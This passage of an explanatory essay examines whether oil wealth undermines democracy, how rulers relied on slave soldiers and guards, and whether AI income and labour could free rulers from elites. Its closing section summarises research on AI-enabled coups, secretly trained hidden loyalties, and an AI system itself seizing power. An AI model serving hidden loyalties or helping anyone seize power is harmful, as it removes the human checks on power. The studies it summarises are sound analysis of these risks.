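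Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, used the same data and models to argue that oil began to matter only recently. No country produced $100 worth of oil per head before 1918, and only four did in 1949. For decades after that, seven large Western companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated contracts and nationalised the industry, a process that peaked in 1973–76. In terms of the bargaining theory, most of these governments gained a large independent revenue from oil only when they took it from the companies.

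Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after about 1980, and found that it strongly held back democracy in the later period. From 1940 to 1980, countries that produced at least $100 of oil per head became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as often. With a threshold of $500 per head, countries below it became democratic five times as often as those above it.

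Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo judged the 53 countries. Many of them became more democratic, but countries without oil did so faster. Looking only at countries with oil doesn't show how democratic they would have become without it.

Andersen and Ross got similar results with any dividing year from 1982 to 1990, so the timing is less precise than the nationalisation explanation suggests. Military governments in much of Latin America and communist ones in eastern Europe also fell during these years. Oil may have helped other oil-rich autocracies survive, or most of them may have been outside the regions where governments were falling. Comparing countries only with the rest of the world in the same year cannot fully tell these possibilities apart.

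### The missing countries

Lall (2017), in *The Missing Dimension of the Political Resource Curse Debate*, argued that researchers disagreed partly because they had left out different countries. Most statistical programs drop a country's data for any year in which even one figure is missing. Autocracies publish fewer figures than democracies, so the remaining data overrepresent democracies.

Haber and Menaldo's main analysis lost two thirds of its possible data in this way. It left out 33 oil-producing autocracies, including every major producer that had never become democratic. Any effect would be clearest in those countries. Ross's 2001 study had the opposite problem, because it left out many poor autocracies without oil, which would have weakened the link.

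Lall filled each gap with several plausible values predicted from the available figures, and let the spread among them reflect his uncertainty. In Ross's study, the estimated effect of oil fell to about a fifth of its original size. When Lall also allowed for differences between regions, it fell to about a tenth and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Haber and Menaldo's estimate changed from positive to slightly negative, but it also could not be distinguished from zero. In Andersen and Ross's version, the extra effect of oil after 1980 grew from −0.147 to −0.203.

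Lall concluded that oil has held back democracy, but only since the nationalisations. He estimated missing values in Haber and Menaldo's data, which raised the number of country-years from 10,195 to 17,206, so about four in ten now include at least one estimated value. He acknowledges that if a government hides figures because they are unusual, the figures that others publish are a poor guide to them. Dropping such countries would normally be worse, however.

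The studies still disagree about change within countries. Andersen and Ross found that after 1980, a country's Polity score falls when its oil income rises. Wright and colleagues also separated the periods before and after 1980, and found no clear evidence in either period that a rise in a country's oil income reduced its chance of becoming a democracy. Both findings may be right, because the studies measured different things. A government that bans a party or rigs a vote can lower its country's score even if the country was not about to become democratic.

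### Is oil the cause?

Researchers cannot give some countries oil at random and watch what happens, so they rely on three main comparisons.

| Comparison | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with oil and countries without, in the same years | Changes that affect the whole world at once | Other lasting differences, such as colonial history or weak government |
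| One country before and after its oil income changes | Lasting differences between countries | Other changes at the same time, or a ruler who chose to pump more |
| Countries whose oil income changes because of events elsewhere | A ruler's own choice to pump more | Large producers that influence the price, or events that affect politics in other ways |

Menaldo developed the main alternative explanation in *The Institutions Curse* (2016). A government with few capable officials struggles to tax incomes or sales, so its leaders look for revenue that is easier to collect. They invite oil companies in on good terms and come to depend on them. Weak government then produces both the oil income and the bad politics, so the two appear together even if oil does no harm.

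In 2001, Ross measured oil exports as a share of a country's economy. If two countries each export $1 billion of oil, that share is 50 percent in a $2 billion economy and 5 percent in a $20 billion one. If bad government has kept the first country poor, its dependence on oil is partly a result of bad government. Most later studies of democracy use oil income per head, which avoids this problem, but a weak government may still look harder for oil.

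Andersen and Aslaksen tried to rule that out as well. In one test they multiplied a country's oil production in the year before the government came to power by the current world price, so that a leader's own decisions about pumping could not affect the result. In another they used proven reserves. Oil was still associated with longer survival, and the estimates for non-democracies were more precise with reserves. But reserves also depend on how much a country has explored for oil, and some of that exploration took place under earlier governments with the same weaknesses.

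In a working paper, the political scientist Stephen Meserve found no predictable link between how centralised a regime was and how many exploratory wells companies drilled in unproven areas, though he describes his measure of centralisation as rough. His result goes against the reverse causation that Fails worried about, in which powerful rulers get more oil because they look for it. Meserve did not directly test Menaldo's claim about weak administration.

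Kristopher Ramsay's 2011 study, which Lall also re-ran, used natural disasters to isolate changes in oil income that rulers did not cause. A hurricane or earthquake in one region can raise the oil price for producers elsewhere. In data on 48 producers from 1968 to 2002, extra income from these price rises went with less democracy, and the result held after Lall filled in the missing data. Haber and Menaldo objected that large exporters usually pump more when prices jump, to steady the market. Disasters therefore affect their income differently, and the result may partly reflect what is special about countries like Saudi Arabia.

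Windfalls also seem to affect some regimes more than others. In *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability*, Francesco Caselli and Andrea Tesei found that windfalls made moderately entrenched autocracies more autocratic but had almost no effect on deeply entrenched ones. In their model, a ruler decides how much to spend on buying votes, intimidating opponents or repression, and one who already faces no serious challenge gains little by spending more. This could help explain why studies that average over all autocracies find small effects, and it suggests that a windfall matters most to a ruler whom others can still challenge.

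Democracies seem to change less. Guyana was already holding competitive elections when companies found large oil reserves off its coast in 2015, and production began in 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll find that oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics as the theory would suggest, though there is now more money to argue over. A few years of production are a short test, however, and Lall's results suggest that oil has made democracies less stable since 1980.

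Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 using a newer set of democracy ratings. Oil appeared to reduce democracy only when they did not account for the institutions a country already had. Accounting for those institutions removes a false link if they existed before the oil, but it hides part of the real effect if earlier oil income helped to shape them.

### Countries that oil helped to create

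Benjamin Smith and the political scientist David Waldner raised a more basic problem, which the University of Virginia's *Prof. Waldner Publishes in PoP* summarises. Country data include only places that became independent states, and oil may have influenced which ones did. They based their argument on the case of the Arabian Peninsula.

Suppose the peninsula once had twenty sheikhdoms, each ruled by a single family, and ten of them had oil. Foreign powers protected the ten with oil, and stronger neighbours absorbed the rest. A researcher who later collects data can compare the surviving ten only with countries elsewhere, many of which are democracies. Because the sheikhdoms without oil are missing from the data, oil appears to have caused autocracy, even though all twenty were autocratic from the start.

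Brunei, a small oil-rich sultanate on Borneo, fits this account. It stayed out of the Malaysian federation in 1963 and later became independent on its own. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces the link between oil and authoritarian rule there to the start of oil exploration under British protection. If Brunei had joined Malaysia, it would appear in these data only as part of a larger country.

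In this argument, oil affects politics by determining which rulers keep a state to rule. But it does not turn power-sharing governments into autocracies, and a country elsewhere that found oil today would probably not follow Kuwait or Brunei. Smith and Waldner go further, arguing that events particular to the Middle East and North Africa explain what others have taken for a worldwide effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether regional differences explain the link between oil and less democracy. In Lall's version of Ross's study, the link nearly vanished once he allowed for regions. Wright and colleagues set the Middle East and North Africa apart and still found that countries with more oil on average became democratic less often, with an estimate only about a sixth smaller.

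This problem affects Fails's result on personal power less than it affects studies that compare countries with one another. Fails compares each country with itself over time, and a sheikhdom that never became a state cannot distort a comparison between Chad in 2000 and Chad in 2008. The result's main weakness is that it comes from a single study, whose scores for personalism rely on researchers' judgement.

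## Can a ruler with money do without the elites' soldiers and officials?

James II of England and the Shah of Iran both had enough money to ignore their taxpayers, and both regimes fell when their armies stopped defending them. A ruler who no longer has to ask for taxes still needs people to fight, guard the palace, keep accounts and collect what others owe him. In much of Europe these people were the nobles and town councillors he was trying not to depend on, or their relatives. Many Muslim rulers avoided this problem by buying their soldiers as slaves or taking them from their families as boys. This freed the rulers from relying on local landowners, but slave soldiers went on to depose and kill rulers in Iraq and Egypt, and the Ottoman sultan's household troops killed him in 1622.

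### Soldiers without families

The Abbasid caliph al-Mu'tasim (r. 833–842), who ruled a large part of the Islamic world from Iraq, built a guard of Turks from Central Asia. He had bought many of them while he was still a prince. Wasif, later one of his leading generals, had been a slave armourer in a Baghdad household. Such soldiers were called *mamluks*, from the Arabic for "owned". Islamic law forbade Muslims to enslave other Muslims, so mamluks came from outside the Muslim world, usually as boys. Their owner had them taught Islam and horsemanship, normally freed them when they were grown, and kept them in his service. They had no land or relatives in the country, so they depended on him.

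Later rulers copied the method. Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240 to 1249, bought large numbers of Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, where the Mongol conquests had filled the slave markets.

Every few years, the Ottoman sultans sent officials to the Christian villages of the Balkans to take some of their own subjects' sons. This levy, the *devshirme*, first appears in written records in 1438 but is probably older. The boys became Muslims and usually worked for Turkish farmers for some years to learn the language. Most then joined the janissaries, the sultan's salaried infantry, who for a long time could not marry while they served. The ablest went to the palace school and could rise to govern provinces.

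The levy gave the sultan officials as well as troops. The Çandarlı, a Turkish noble family, had supplied grand viziers, or chief ministers, for much of the century before Mehmed II took Constantinople in 1453. He executed Çandarlı Halil that year, and for a long time afterwards most grand viziers were men of slave origin. The sultan could confiscate the fortune of a grand vizier he dismissed, and the man had no regional supporters to return to. Some of these men did keep ties to home. Sokollu Mehmed, who had been taken in the levy from a Serb family in Bosnia, was a vizier when the sultan restored the Serbian patriarchate in 1557, and one of Sokollu's relatives became patriarch.

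A ruler needed cash to keep his own soldiers. Much of the Ottoman cavalry lived on the revenue of villages that the sultan assigned to them, but he had to pay the janissaries wages from his treasury. An Egyptian sultan had to buy each mamluk and feed him for years before he could fight.

### Slave armies and feudal armies

Early medieval kings in western Europe had little cash and had to rely on landowners for troops. Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, argue that this made the kings safer in the long run. They compared the lengths of Christian kings' and Muslim sultans' reigns in the centuries before 1500. In the eighth century, reigns were about equally short in both regions. Sometime in the tenth century, European reigns began to grow longer than Islamic ones, partly because Europeans overthrew their kings less often.

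Blaydes and Chaney begin their explanation with Charlemagne, who could not collect enough tax to pay an army and so required landholders to contribute troops. Small landholders joined their land to that of bigger ones to avoid serving, which created great estates. Kings also wanted horsemen, whose equipment only rich men could afford, and rewarded them with more land. The resulting barons had their own soldiers and could bargain with the king. Sultans with slave armies did not need the local notables, who therefore had little to bargain with. Blaydes and Chaney suggest this difference may be why the Glorious Revolution happened in England and not in Egypt.

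A ruler who no longer depended on local elites may have become less safe. One possible reason comes from Boix and Svolik's model, in which allies who can check a ruler in a council do not have to threaten rebellion every time they suspect him. Barons could dispute a tax with their king without rebelling, while a sultan's officers had fewer ways to restrain him short of removing him.

In *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, a post on the academic blog Broadstreet, the economic historian Koyama calls the finding simple and powerful but thinks historians have ignored it. Many of them no longer use the word "feudalism". Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had invented much of the supposed legal bond between lord and vassal. Koyama thinks social scientists can keep the word if they define it properly.

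The dates are a bigger difficulty. Koyama notes that rulers relied on levies long before Charlemagne, and that heavy cavalry charges date from the late eleventh or early twelfth century. Reigns had begun to diverge around a century or more earlier, so the cost of warhorses cannot have started the divergence, though it may have widened it.

China is a harder case for the argument because its emperors had no parliament and no barons of the European kind. Wang (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, reports that their reigns averaged close to 20 years in the eighteenth century, about the same as in Europe. His earlier Broadstreet post, *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit*, compares the probability that rivals would depose a ruler. It fell below 30 percent for Chinese emperors after the seventeenth century, stayed around 30 percent for European monarchs until the nineteenth, and reached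 almost 60 percent for rulers in the Islamic world in the eighteenth. The Ottomans had stopped levying Christian boys by then, so slave recruitment alone cannot explain why these rulers were still so insecure.

Rules of succession may explain part of the gap. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and found that subjects deposed fewer of them where the eldest son inherited. Under that rule, nobles knew who would reward their loyalty after the king died, and a young heir could wait for the throne. The book that followed, which Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* summarises, covers 27 monarchies and also links inheritance by the eldest son to fewer civil wars at successions. The Mamluk sultans of Egypt had both slave armies and no settled rule of succession, so comparing them with European rulers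 cannot easily separate the effects of the two. But fewer than half of the Chinese emperors who inherited by descent were eldest sons, so inheritance by the eldest son was not essential to a long reign.

Long reigns are also weak evidence of whether a ruler shared power. After 1660 Denmark's kings ruled without the estates for almost two centuries, and none of them lost the throne.

### When the guards chose the ruler

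In 861 al-Mu'tasim's son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil, ordered officials to confiscate Wasif's estates, and soon afterwards soldiers of the Turkish guard murdered the caliph. Four caliphs followed in nine years, all at the mercy of rival military factions. One of them, al-Mu'tazz, could not pay the troops in 869. He asked his mother for 50,000 dinars, and she told him she had nothing. The soldiers deposed him, he died in their custody, and they later found that she had hidden a fortune many times that size. Wasif had started without a family, but his son Salih inherited his position and was a leader of the officers who removed al-Mu'tazz.

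In Egypt the mamluks took the throne. Al-Salih Ayyub died in 1249 while a French crusade was advancing towards Cairo. His mamluks defeated the crusaders, and in 1250 they murdered his heir, Turanshah, who had begun to promote his own followers over them. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Of the first thirteen sultans, only Baybars and Qalawun consolidated their power and avoided being deposed or assassinated by rivals. Baybars had helped to kill his predecessor, Qutuz, who had not given some leading commanders the governorships he had promised them. When a commander in Damascus then declared himself ruler, Baybars tried to win him back with gifts and robes of honour, but the commander refused them and Baybars had to send an army.

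Buying soldiers also made the sultans dependent on their suppliers. A mamluk's son could not normally become a mamluk, so the sultans had to buy new boys each generation. Many came from the Black Sea on Genoese ships, through straits that the Byzantine emperor controlled, and the sultans made treaties with him to keep the route open.

The mamluks acquired some of the security that European barons had. At first they held land as grants that the sultan could take back when their service ended. *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (Blaydes 2018) shows that land moved out of this system over time. *Mamluks, Property Rights, and Economic Development* (Blaydes 2019) connects the change to a bargain between the mamluks and the sultan. Officers who could not pass on their rank put land into religious endowments that their descendants managed, and sultans found this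 land much harder to recover.

The janissaries took longer to become dangerous. Their number grew from 7,841 in 1484 to 13,599 in 1574 and 37,627 in 1609, because sultans wanted more infantry with muskets and janissaries were by then marrying and enrolling their sons. In 1589 they revolted over wages paid in debased coin, and Murad III gave them the heads of the officials they blamed. Afterwards, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, they began to demand higher wages to keep up with inflation, and they revolted more often in the next century.

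Osman II, who became sultan in 1618, blamed the janissaries for a failed campaign against Poland. In 1622 he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, which the troops suspected was a cover for recruiting a new army in the provinces. The janissaries and the household cavalry rebelled, and religious scholars joined them the next day. The rebels forced their way into the palace, made Osman's uncle Mustafa sultan, and then killed Osman in a fortress prison. Some historians now compare the revolt with the English removal of kings. They see the janissaries as having become a check on the sultan, though the janissaries had no regular assembly in which to refuse him. Historians had long treated the revolt as a mutiny and a sign of Ottoman decline.

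In the 1790s, the Ottoman sultan Selim III tried to end his dependence on the janissaries by setting up a separate treasury to pay for a new army with European training. When garrison troops rebelled in 1807, he disbanded the new army to calm them, but they deposed him anyway. Mahmud II succeeded in destroying the janissaries in 1826 because he had first won over the religious scholars and the artillery, which shelled the janissaries' barracks. His men executed 6,000 or more of them.

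### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call this problem the guardianship dilemma, because a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. The usual argument is that the ruler must pay a general at least as much as the general could expect to gain from a coup. Suppose the throne is worth 100 to the general, his coup would succeed four times in ten, and failure would leave him with nothing. An attempt is then worth 40 to him, so the ruler must pay him at least 40 to stay loyal. A stronger army would protect the ruler better against other enemies, but if it also raised the coup's chance of success to six in ten, he would have to pay at least 60.

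A windfall does not solve this by itself, because it makes the throne a richer prize and so raises the general's price.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, object that the usual logic leaves out the enemy. A general who overthrows the government must then defeat whoever was threatening it. Suppose control of the state is worth 100 and a coup succeeds four times in ten. With no enemy, the ruler must pay the general 40 to keep him loyal. Now suppose a united army would repel an invader eight times in ten, but an army that has just fought a coup would do so only four times in ten. The coup is now worth 0.4 × 0.4 × 100 = 16. A loyal general is paid only if the state survives, so 20 is enough to keep him (0.8 × 20 = 16), half what the ruler would pay without the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger lies in uncertainty about the enemy. A general who knows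 that the enemy is weak may want nearly 40 while the ruler, who thinks it is strong, offers 20.

Some of the murders above fit this idea. The mamluks killed Turanshah after they had beaten the crusaders, and they killed Qutuz weeks after he led them to victory over the Mongols. Osman had made peace with Poland the previous autumn. But these are all successful coups, and testing the idea would also require a list of armies that stayed loyal.

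Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) revises the dilemma differently. Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing when a crowd or a rebel army comes for him. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies more for this reason than because of coups, since a competent army can often survive a change of regime. In the example, suppose the general expects the next government to keep him on at a salary of 30. He will fight only if the ruler offers him at least 37.5, because he has an 80% chance of collecting it. A guard that the next government would disband will still fight for 20.

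This helps explain why rulers prefer guards whom everyone else dislikes. It also fits the last days of the Iranian monarchy, when the Shah's generals declared the army neutral in February 1979. Several had misjudged their prospects under the new government, which shot them within days.

Sharing power with civilians involves a similar risk. Paine (2020), in *The Dictator's Power-Sharing Dilemma*, describes the standard view that strong outside threats force a ruler to bring rival elites into the government, even though this puts them close enough to stage a coup. He thinks the choice also depends on what the elites would lose if the masses took over. A landowner who fears a revolution may be a safer minister than one who could make terms with the rebels.

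Some rulers manage to share power with soldiers. Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied regimes that came to power through rebellion. Rebel leaders fighting a long war have to give their commanders real authority to win battles. By the time they win the war, each side has seen for years how the other behaves, so each can believe the other's promises. Meng and Paine report that 78 percent of the rebel regimes founded in Africa after independence were still in power when they wrote. Angola's government, which came to power by winning a war against Portugal in 1975, is a rebel regime that has had oil throughout its rule, but oil revenue alone could not have bought its rulers' war record.

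### Guards in oil states

Oil money pays for modern versions of these forces. Bahrain's Sunni rulers, who face a Shia majority, have recruited police and soldiers from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. These recruits and Saudi troops helped put down the 2011 uprising. Around the same time, the United Arab Emirates hired a company run by Erik Prince, the American founder of the security firm Blackwater, to raise a battalion of 800 foreign soldiers for $529 million. Foreign recruits have no vote or local relatives, and they usually have no right to stay if they lose their jobs.

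Foreign soldiers are better at protecting a ruling family from its subjects than at protecting a ruler from his own relatives. When the emir of Qatar's son deposed him in 1995, foreign soldiers had no particular reason to prefer the father, because the son would keep paying them.

Rulers also build parallel forces, armed units outside the regular army that can fight it if it rebels. Saudi Arabia's National Guard recruits from tribes loyal to the ruling family and has its own commander. In 1964 it helped decide a power struggle by surrounding King Saud's palace in support of the princes removing him. Its commander, Prince Abdullah, kept the post for more than forty years and became king in 2005.

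In other oil states, the guard itself removed the ruler. The commander of Iraq's Republican Guard helped the Baath Party overthrow the president in July 1968, and within two weeks the Baathists removed the commander too. In Gabon, Ali Bongo succeeded his father, Omar, in 2009. In August 2023, officers led by the commander of the Republican Guard, Brice Oligui Nguema, deposed Ali Bongo just after officials declared he had won another election.

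Libya shows both kinds of betrayal that Paine describes. Muammar Gaddafi had kept his regular army weak and relied on brigades led by his sons and other relatives. In 2011 many regular units in the east joined the rebels or stayed in their barracks, while the brigades fought for months. He still lost, because NATO's air forces supported the rebels.

The political scientist Erica De Bruin collected data on the security forces of 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Coups failed more often where a ruler had parallel forces, but attempts were no less common, and the risk of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Osman II died at that early stage, before he had raised a regiment. De Bruin's results cover countries with and without oil together, so they do not show whether oil makes parallel forces more effective. The rise in military spending that Wright and colleagues found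 does not show this either, because it does not separate spending on guards from spending on regular troops.

### What money replaces

Money can end a ruler's dependence on people who contribute only money, such as the merchants of Kuwait. It can also end his dependence on landowners who bring soldiers and notables who collect taxes, if he can find others to do the work. Replacing officials is safer than replacing soldiers, because a clerk without followers can steal from a ruler but can seldom remove him. Ottoman sultans executed dozens of grand viziers, while soldiers deposed most of the sultans who lost their thrones.

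A ruler who hires his own soldiers comes to depend on whoever commands them. These soldiers also make different demands from the elites. Barons and towns asked for rules about future taxes, which could protect other people too. The janissaries in 1589 asked for good coin and the execution of some officials, and the Egyptian mamluks wanted governorships and land they could leave to their children. A ruler may still prefer such soldiers to a parliament, because he can satisfy them one payment at a time. His subjects are worse off, because they have no share in what the soldiers win.

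A ruler can reduce this dependence by dividing his forces and choosing their commanders himself, but that takes more than revenue. For decades, different branches of the Saudi ruling family ran the army, the National Guard and the interior ministry's police, all paid for by oil. In 2017 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, already defence minister, displaced the interior minister and arrested the head of the Guard, King Abdullah's son Mutaib. Men he chose took over the police and the Guard. His relatives lost their hold over him only then, although the state had long had oil revenue.

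## Could income and labour from AI remove elites' leverage?

Oil money paid Saudi Arabia's soldiers, but the crown prince still had to replace the relatives who commanded them. Artificial intelligence (AI) could one day give a ruler both money he does not have to request and workers with no families or followers. A government might tax the profits of AI companies and use AI systems as clerks, police and soldiers.

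In late 2026, income from AI is far too small to free a large government from its taxpayers. AI labour may weaken the leverage of officers and officials sooner. But a government that gets this labour from a few companies comes to depend on them, and the US military has already fought one such company in court over who sets the terms.

### Living on AI instead of taxpayers

Economists use the term "resource curse" for the poor record of many countries that are rich in oil or minerals. Some writers warn that AI could bring a similar "intelligence curse". They argue that governments build schools, roads and courts partly because productive people pay more tax, and that companies pay skilled workers well because rivals would otherwise hire them. If AI did the same work more cheaply, governments and companies would gain little by investing in people. Governments would live on taxes from the companies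 that make or use AI, much as a rentier state lives on oil revenue.

These writers expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, and rulers who have it still need people to pump it and run the ministries, whereas AI keeps improving and might do those jobs as well. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. A government that came close to depending on AI companies as much as these two depend on oil would be in trouble.

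The argument is mainly about ordinary citizens. The people who own AI companies, chips, land and power stations would be richer than ever and would pay most of the taxes, so under the bargaining theory they should gain leverage over the government. Other elites, such as lawyers, engineers and managers, would lose leverage because their standing depends on scarce skills, which AI could make plentiful.

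In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) also compare such governments to rentier states. They write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Kuwait's merchants grew richer after oil revenue began. The Gulf cases suggest that people who lose their leverage may still live well, as long as the ruler finds it useful to pay them.

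Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show what would happen to taxes on work. The most a government can raise from these taxes, as a share of the economy, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40 percent of income, the maximum is 46 percent of the economy. It falls to 18 percent if capital takes 80 percent, and to 5 percent if capital takes 95 percent. Governments would then have to tax something else, even if they did not want to become independent of their taxpayers.

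### Taxes, soldiers and judges

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways states depend on their citizens. Citizens pay taxes. They staff the police and army, which can overthrow a government, stand aside while others do so, or refuse orders. They also write, interpret and enforce the laws. AI could take over much of this work without anyone planning to reduce the public's influence, because a state that kept using people might fall behind its rivals.

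Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about humanity as a whole, but much of what they describe applies to elites. Officers decide whether to defend a ruler, and judges decide whether he may collect a tax. Officials can delay his orders or build a following of their own. AI officials, if people managed to control them, would not form "independent power bases", take bribes or object on grounds of conscience. Ottoman sultans wanted similarly obedient officials when they took boys for the palace school.

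A ruler might escape one kind of dependence but not the others. If he had plenty of AI revenue but a human army, his officers could still desert him, as James II's did.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as governments that already depend less on their citizens. This is their weakest evidence, because researchers still dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Their points about soldiers and judges do not depend on that dispute, but they rest on reasoning about what officials do now, because no state has yet been run mainly by AI.

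### A coup without accomplices

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) deals most directly with elites. Davidson and his colleagues argue that anyone who wants to seize power, or keep it illegally, has always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers must follow orders, officials must carry out decisions, and workers must keep the economy going. If AI systems could do enough of this work, a head of state or the head of an AI company might need only a few accomplices.

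Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about three situations. A leader might replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might secretly train a widely used system to serve him. Or a small group might have sole access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and let several institutions use the most powerful systems.

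In the earlier example from Boix and Svolik's model of the ruling coalition, a ruler who held 10 percent of the power in a country fell if allies with 40 percent of the coalition's remaining power deserted him. If AI soldiers and officials raised his own share to 40 percent, he would fall only if every ally deserted. He would also have fewer allies to pay, and both changes could happen without any increase in his money.

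But somebody has to train, update and give orders to the AI systems. The guardianship dilemma would apply to the engineers and commanders who control them, and possibly to the systems themselves. One commenter on the paper argued that a person who used AI to seize power would make it easy for the AI to seize power instead, because he would have to trust it and could not easily use people to keep it in check. Slave soldiers had to agree among themselves before they killed a sultan, but thousands of copies of one AI system might not need to, because they might share the same flaw or hidden instruction.

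### Who owns the income?

In most oil-producing countries, the government owns the oil in the ground, but AI income goes first to companies and their shareholders, and the government receives only what it can tax. In the bargaining example, a government that wants 100 units of money and gets 90 from its own oilfield concedes 12.5 to taxpayers for the remaining 10. If the 90 came instead from a single AI company that could move abroad or stop work, the government would still concede 12.5 to taxpayers, but it would also concede 112.5 to the company. The total of 125 is the same as it would concede with no income of its own, though most of the concessions would now go to the company.

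Competition would help the government. If several companies could supply the 90, each would know that its refusal would do the government little harm. The government could also force a company to pay, but companies can avoid this. Large technology companies, according to Irwin and colleagues, shift their software and patents to affiliates in countries with low taxes. Bates and Lien's argument about merchants therefore applies to AI companies, at least until a government controls the computers and the people who run them.

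Smaller countries may receive very little of the income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) estimates the "AI rent", the share of an economy's output that goes to the owners of AI models. The share settles at about an eighth if the owners' pricing power stays constant, reaches about a quarter if they can charge more as their models become essential, and approaches half if they also take over a growing part of all production. Foreigners own about 70 percent of the capital in the mildest case and at least 95 percent in the most extreme. A government in that position would be more like an oil importer paying foreign companies than a Gulf monarchy living on oil income.

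### Fifty billion dollars against five trillion

OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales extended over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. Earlier reports had put it at about $70 billion, a figure Mills (2026) corrected in October in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

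The US government collected $5.40 trillion in the year to September 2026 and spent $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Taking all of OpenAI's revenue for a year at the November rate would have covered two and a half days of that spending.

| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of federal receipts |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of OpenAI's revenue, like the Castilian king's share of silver | 10 | 0.2% |
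| All of OpenAI's revenue | 50 | 0.9% |
| Net income from tariffs, fiscal 2026 | 173 | 3.2% |
| Interest and other costs of the federal debt, fiscal 2026 | 1,360 | 25% |
| Income needed to match silver's peak share in Castile | 1,566 | 29% |

To match Castile's 29 percent, the federal government would need about 31 times OpenAI's whole revenue. If AI companies together sold ten times as much as OpenAI, kept 30 percent as profit and paid the federal rate of 21 percent on it, the government would receive $31.5 billion, or 0.6 percent of its receipts. Even Castile's share did not free Philip II from the Cortes.

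These figures could grow quickly. If $50 billion doubled every year, it would pass $1.566 trillion in five years. But OpenAI's revenue had barely changed for two months, and the company expects to spend $45 billion more in cash this year than it takes in. A company that loses money owes little or no tax on profits.

For now, the US federal government depends mainly on taxing people's earnings. From October 2025 to April 2026 it collected $3.32 trillion, of which $2.83 trillion, or 85 percent, came from individual income and payroll taxes, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Employers and other payers withheld most of that money before people received it. Corporate income tax, the main channel through which AI profits would reach the government, fell by $86 billion, or 24 percent, in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, according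 to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). One likely reason is a 2025 law that lets companies deduct the cost of many investments immediately.

Automation could reduce the government's revenue before it makes rulers financially independent. An American who earns $100,000 generates roughly $28,000 in federal income and payroll taxes. If a company replaces that worker with AI that costs $20,000 and keeps the other $80,000 as profit, it owes about $18,000 in tax. The government loses about a third of the revenue and may also have to pay the worker benefits. If the bargaining theory is right, it would then concede more to whoever still has money.

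### Borrowing against future AI income

A government that expected a large AI income might borrow against it, as Philip II borrowed against silver. The United States already owes more than $40 trillion, about 7.4 times its yearly receipts, while Philip's long-term bonds came to seven times his yearly revenue when he died. Lenders charge the United States much lower interest than they charged him, so its debt costs a quarter of its receipts, compared with roughly half for Philip.

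Lenders to the United States rely on its power to tax the whole economy, so any expected gain from AI only adds to that tax base. A president cannot borrow against the gain without Congress, which must authorise federal debt. Cox showed how much the English Parliament gained once kings could no longer borrow without its approval. An autocrat who could pledge AI revenue to foreign banks would not need a legislature's approval, though he would have to convince the banks that the revenue would last.

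Investors have already given AI companies large sums. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, raised $81 billion when it went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). A source told Fortune that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. At this year's rate of spending, that would last less than three years.

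Money from investors makes AI companies less dependent on governments, but it also gives investors some leverage. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after it cut the amount and the valuation it wanted. A ruler who relied on AI companies for money would also be exposed to their investors, whose confidence can fall in a day. On 4 December, after the report on OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, fell 12 percent.

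### Who could withhold it?

A ruler with an oilfield depends on a small number of oil workers, as the Shah of Iran found when they went on strike. A ruler who relied on AI would depend on a longer chain of people, who design and make chips, run data centres, supply electricity and train the models. Some of these steps have few suppliers, so a refusal at any of those steps could hurt the ruler.

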